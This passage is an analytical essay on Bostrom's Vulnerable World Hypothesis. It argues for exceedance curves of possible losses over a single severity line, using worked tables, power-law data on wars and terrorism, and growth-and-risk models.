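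The metaphor also misleads about balls that are not black, because drawing a ball is a single event and its color seems to settle what happens next. Discovering a technology like A would most likely not lead to catastrophe. People might also reduce the 10 per cent chance after the discovery, for instance by limiting who can use the technology, even if the world never counted as stabilized.

A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* rejects the colors and says there is "only gray". He compares the urn of inventions with an urn of literature, in which a black ball would be a combination of words that drove masses of people to suicide or murder. He finds both ideas absurd because technologies, like books, don't appear without a context. He says we already have fairly easy ways to make weapons of mass destruction and have adjusted our laws and policing to deal with them.

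The comparison with books fails because no book has ever killed everyone in a city within minutes, and a nuclear weapon can. We therefore can't dismiss a more accessible weapon of that kind as absurd. The remark about laws and policing is better, but each such adjustment is a small step out of the semi-anarchic default condition, so it supports Bostrom's view that a technology's danger depends partly on how the world governs it.

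## Replacing the line with a curve of possible losses

An exceedance curve can describe a dangerous technology without calling it black or gray. This graph gives, for each size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. Flood planners use the same idea because they need to know how likely the water is to reach each height, and a label such as "severe" doesn't include that information.

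To draw a curve of possible losses, we choose a period, such as a year, and a unit of loss, such as deaths. We list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Then, for each size of loss, we add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least that large. The curve plots these totals against the size of the loss. It can fall or stay level as losses grow, but it can't rise, because any year with at least ten million deaths is also a year with at least one million.

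Suppose one technology has a 50 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000 people and a 5 per cent chance of killing a million, and never does anything worse. Another has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing 2 billion people and otherwise does no harm.

| Deaths in a year | Frequent moderate losses | Rare extreme losses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 | 55% | 0.005% |
| At least 1 million | 5% | 0.005% |
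| At least 10 million | 0% | 0.005% |
| At least 1.23 billion | 0% | 0.005% |

The first curve starts high on the left, drops at 100,000 deaths and ends at a million. The second stays barely above zero and ends at 2 billion. The area under an exceedance curve equals the expected loss, which is 100,000 deaths a year for both technologies. Both are also gray in Bostrom's scheme, but over a century the first is about 99 per cent likely to cause at least one year with a million deaths, while the second has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing 2 billion people.

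On this kind of graph, a technology is a black ball if its curve is at 95 per cent or higher at a loss of 15 per cent of humanity. The rest of the curve makes no difference, which is why technologies B and C got different colors in the earlier comparison.

The VWH could also be expressed as a curve showing, for each size of loss, how likely technology is to cause at least that much damage by a given date if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. A second curve could show the same probabilities for a world with stronger policing and governance. The area between the curves would measure how much harm those measures prevent.

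### Bostrom's five outcomes

Bostrom provides numbers for a curve when he argues that a smaller apocalyptic residual would help surprisingly little. He imagines a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He suggests it may be roughly equally likely that the technology would let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The table gives each outcome a 20 per cent chance and assumes a population of 8.2 billion.

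| Deaths from one use | Chance of at least this many | Contribution to expected deaths | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 0.2 million | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 80% | 2 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 60% | 20 million | 1% |
| 1 billion | 40% | 200 million | 11% |
| 8.2 billion | 20% | 1.64 billion | 88% |

The expected toll is about 1.86 billion deaths. Only the last outcome exceeds the severity line of 1.23 billion deaths in one use, but it accounts for 88 per cent of the expected deaths. The billion-death outcome, just below the line, accounts for about 11 per cent. Counting only outcomes above the line would therefore miss just 12 per cent of the expected deaths, so the line is a fair approximation here.

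The line works because the worst outcome is as likely as the others and kills far more people. If the technology could not kill everyone, and each of the other four outcomes had a 25 per cent chance, the expected death toll would be 278 million, all of it below the line. If all five outcomes were possible but each was a tenth as likely as the next smaller one, they would contribute almost equally to the expected death toll, and the line would capture only about 17 per cent of it.

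The choice of five round numbers matters less. If we spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from one million deaths to 8.2 billion, the expected toll falls by half, to about 910 million. Outcomes above the line still account for 85 per cent of it.

These figures are for one use. A weapon that kills 100 million people at a time would also cross the line after thirteen uses, so a full curve for the technology has to combine deaths per use with the likely number of uses.

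### A separate line for each response

A line makes more sense when it comes from a decision. Suppose a response costs c and lowers the probability of a loss H by d. If we care only about expected losses, it is worth taking when:

d × H > c, which is the same as H > c/d

The fraction c/d is the severity line for that response. The line is low if the response is effective and imposes little burden, and high if it is weak or burdensome. Bostrom chose his line with drastic remedies in mind, so it is the line for a very burdensome response.

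This example values preventing one death at $1 million so that money and deaths can be compared in the same unit. Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year for the High-tech Panopticon comes to about $1.15 trillion for 8.2 billion people. If the system lowered the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its line would be $1.15 trillion divided by 0.001, or $1,150 trillion, which is equivalent to 1.15 billion deaths. The table compares this with a program to screen the customers of DNA synthesis companies. All the inputs except the $140 are invented.

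| Response | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly probability | Deaths above which it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | $1 billion | 0.01 points | 10 million (0.1% of humanity) |
| Panopticon, counting only money | $1.15 trillion | 0.1 points | 1.15 billion (14%) |
| Panopticon, counting only money, ten times as effective | $1.15 trillion | 1 point | 115 million (1.4%) |
| Panopticon, with lost privacy and the risk of tyranny counted as four times the money | $5.74 trillion | 0.1 points | 5.74 billion (70%) |

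The 14 per cent in the second row is close to Bostrom's 15 only by coincidence. The lines differ by a factor of more than 500. Anyone who used 15 per cent for all four responses would, for example, reject customer screening against a technology that could kill 500 million people, even though the expected benefit would be fifty times the cost.

Most responses affect losses of several sizes at once. The benefit is the area between the curves with and without the response, so we don't need a line. Suppose the Panopticon lowers the yearly chance that somebody uses the five-outcome technology by 0.1 percentage points. It would then prevent 1.86 million expected deaths a year, worth $1.86 trillion, which is more than it costs in money. If the technology could not kill everyone, the Panopticon would prevent only 278,000 expected deaths a year, worth about a quarter of its cost. Screening would be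 worth its cost in both cases.

The rule treats the loss of a billion lives as exactly a thousand times as bad as the loss of a million. Some people will think it is worse than that. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, say that a war that kills 500,000 people is arguably worse than a number of smaller wars, because its indirect consequences are greater. A planner who agrees can give large losses extra weight. That would lower the line for every response that prevents such losses, but different responses would still have different lines.

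### The tail in wars and terrorist attacks

How well a single line approximates the curve depends on how fast the probability falls as losses grow. Researchers have measured this rate for wars and terrorist attacks, but not for technologies that devastate civilization.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α, and he estimated α at 1.53. To show how strange such distributions are, he imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with their actual average of about 1.7 meters. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

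*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a longer and less reliable record of 565 events since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civil wars and the violence of the bloodiest dictatorships. Its tail estimate corresponds to an α of about 1.67. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyzes 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and finds an α of 2.4 for those that killed at least ten people.

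| Data | α | Frequency of events at least ten times as large | Expected deaths from each tenfold range, compared with the range below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | 1.53 | 30% | 3 times |
| Violent conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | about 1.67 | 22% | 2.2 times |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | 2.4 | 4% | 0.4 times |

The largest events account for most of the expected deaths when α is below 2, as in Bostrom's five outcomes, and smaller events do when it is above 2. If Clauset's curve for wars continued up to the whole population, wars above the severity line would account for about 59 per cent of the expected battle deaths. The same calculation for terrorism gives 0.03 per cent. A line at 15 per cent of humanity would therefore roughly summarise the risk from war but be useless for terrorism. Both calculations go far beyond the data, since the deadliest war on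 record, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb also give average waiting times between conflicts, which amount to an exceedance curve for real events. A conflict with at least a million deaths came every 34 years on average, one with at least ten million every 133 years, and one with at least 50 million every 346 years. Conflicts in the last group were about a tenth as frequent as those in the first, although the minimum death toll was fifty times higher.

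By one estimate, conflict in China's Three Kingdoms period killed 19 per cent of the world population, the largest share of any conflict studied. That would put it above Bostrom's line of 15 per cent, though the deaths were spread over most of a century. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths, or from 3 to 15 per cent of the people then alive. We can't determine from the evidence which side of the line the rebellion falls on, but a curve of possible losses can still include that range.

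### Models of growth and risk

Economists have built models in which people choose how much risk to accept for growth. Bostrom cites *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016), which models an economy where some innovations raise consumption and others save or threaten lives. Jones finds that under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. Society then comes to prefer safety, and the best growth rate may be well below the highest feasible one.

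For example, suppose that a person who consumes y units in a year gets a utility of 5 − 1/y. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/y² to that utility. Dividing the year's utility by this gain gives the value of a year of life in units of consumption, 5y² − y. When consumption doubles from 1 unit to 2, the value of a year of life rises from 4 units to 18, a factor of 4.5. If the cost of a safety measure doubled along with consumption, its severity line would fall by more than half, so richer societies should take precautions against smaller losses.

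Later models concentrate on existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, finds that, under moderate assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls as an economy grows, because people become rich enough to spend more on safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that faster growth may raise the hazard rate, the risk of catastrophe per period, but still typically lower the chance that catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that civilization spends less time at each level of technology. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a year for a hundred years gives a total risk of 63 per cent. If faster growth raised the hazard to 1.5 per cent a year but cut the dangerous period to fifty years, the total risk would be 53 per cent.

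The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) argues that stagnation isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. It concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This conclusion depends on wealth and new technology making people safer.

The two kinds of model are continuous in different ways. Jones weighs lives against consumption, so even a small loss of life counts. In the models of existential risk, the probability can take any value, but the catastrophe is all or nothing. A technology that killed 14 per cent of humanity and left its long-term prospects intact would not affect the hazard rate in these models. They have no probability line like Bostrom's, but they still have a severity line, which is much higher than his.

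### What a curve costs

A curve requires many estimates instead of the one needed for a line, and lost economic output needs a separate curve. When two technologies' curves cross, as with the frequent and the rare losses above, ranking the technologies requires deciding how to weigh small losses against large ones. Officials also need conditions they can check before acting, so treaties and emergency laws will probably keep some cut-offs. Each treaty or law can have its own cut-off, based on how burdensome the resulting measure would be.

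Expected losses are also unstable when the tail is heavy. If α is below 2, a power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean, and one huge event can change the average of any real sample. Cirillo (2020), in *Forecasting*, answers that the mean for war deaths must be finite, since no war can kill more people than exist, although it is hard to estimate. He and Taleb had estimated it for conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths when scaled to today's population. The average in the data was 17.7 million deaths, but their corrected mean was 36.9 million.

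A cut-off has the same problem. Extending Clauset's curve to 1.23 billion battle deaths gives about a 5 per cent chance per century of a war that large. The chance would be about 10 per cent if α were one standard error lower, and about 2 per cent if it were one standard error higher. Bostrom's five outcomes show a similar sensitivity. If we halve the chance that everyone dies, from 20 to 10 per cent, and share the difference among the other four outcomes, the chance of crossing the line falls by half, which is more than the 43 per cent fall in the expected toll.

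For technologies that don't exist yet, the probabilities are guesses, and estimates can vary widely even when they are based on past events. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of at least one terrorist attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 in the decade from 2012. Their estimates ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the type of curve and the number of attacks they assumed. White (2013), in his *Discussion*, objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder*, replied that the sizes of attacks follow such a regular pattern that the frequency of small ones may give accurate estimates for large ones. That reply is reasonable for familiar weapons, but it doesn't apply to an invention that changes the pattern.

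The pattern can also change without anyone being able to tell. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 is still consistent with an unchanged risk of large wars, and would have to last about another century to be good evidence of a change. We should expect far more doubt about a technology nobody has used than about wars, for which we have two hundred years of data.

But calling a technology gray also requires a guess about its probabilities, which the label doesn't show. The decision rule shows how accurate that guess has to be. Against a catastrophe that would kill 1.23 billion people, the screening program is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability by about one in a million. The table assumed a reduction more than a hundred times larger, so the assumption could be badly wrong without changing the decision. The Panopticon would have to lower the probability by about one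 in a thousand to justify its monetary cost alone, which is almost exactly what the table assumed. That is so close to breaking even that neither a line nor a curve can settle whether the Panopticon is worthwhile.

### Collapse as a real discontinuity

The best defense of a cut-off is that civilization might have a breaking point. In the more pessimistic version of the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom describes law and order collapsing completely. Societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and pestilence follow. The disintegration might end only when nobody can build a bomb any more. The loss could then jump from some ruined cities to most of humanity, with few outcomes in between.

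An exceedance curve can represent such a jump. If a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of humanity always leads to a collapse that kills 60 per cent, final tolls between those figures never occur, and the curve is flat between them. Drawing the line anywhere in that range gives the same result, so Bostrom's 15 per cent would do as well as 40.

That defense needs evidence about where the breaking point lies. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent of humanity killed, and a collapse raises the final toll to 60 per cent. The expected final toll would be about 31 per cent for a catastrophe that initially killed 14 per cent, and about 35 per cent for one that initially killed 16 per cent. The expected toll rises gradually, as it did with the uncertain tipping point for small harms.

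Wars show no sign of a breaking point within the range of sizes observed. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars were an exception and tended to die down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Large wars can therefore grow out of small ones without crossing a threshold in size, but none of these wars came anywhere near killing a tenth of humanity, the level at which a collapse might begin.

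We know that the loss jumps at extinction, because nobody is left to recover. If we counted extinction as ten times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, to allow for lost future generations, it would account for almost 99 per cent of the expected loss across Bostrom's five outcomes. A cut-off at extinction, rather than at the death of 15 per cent of the population, would then be an excellent approximation.
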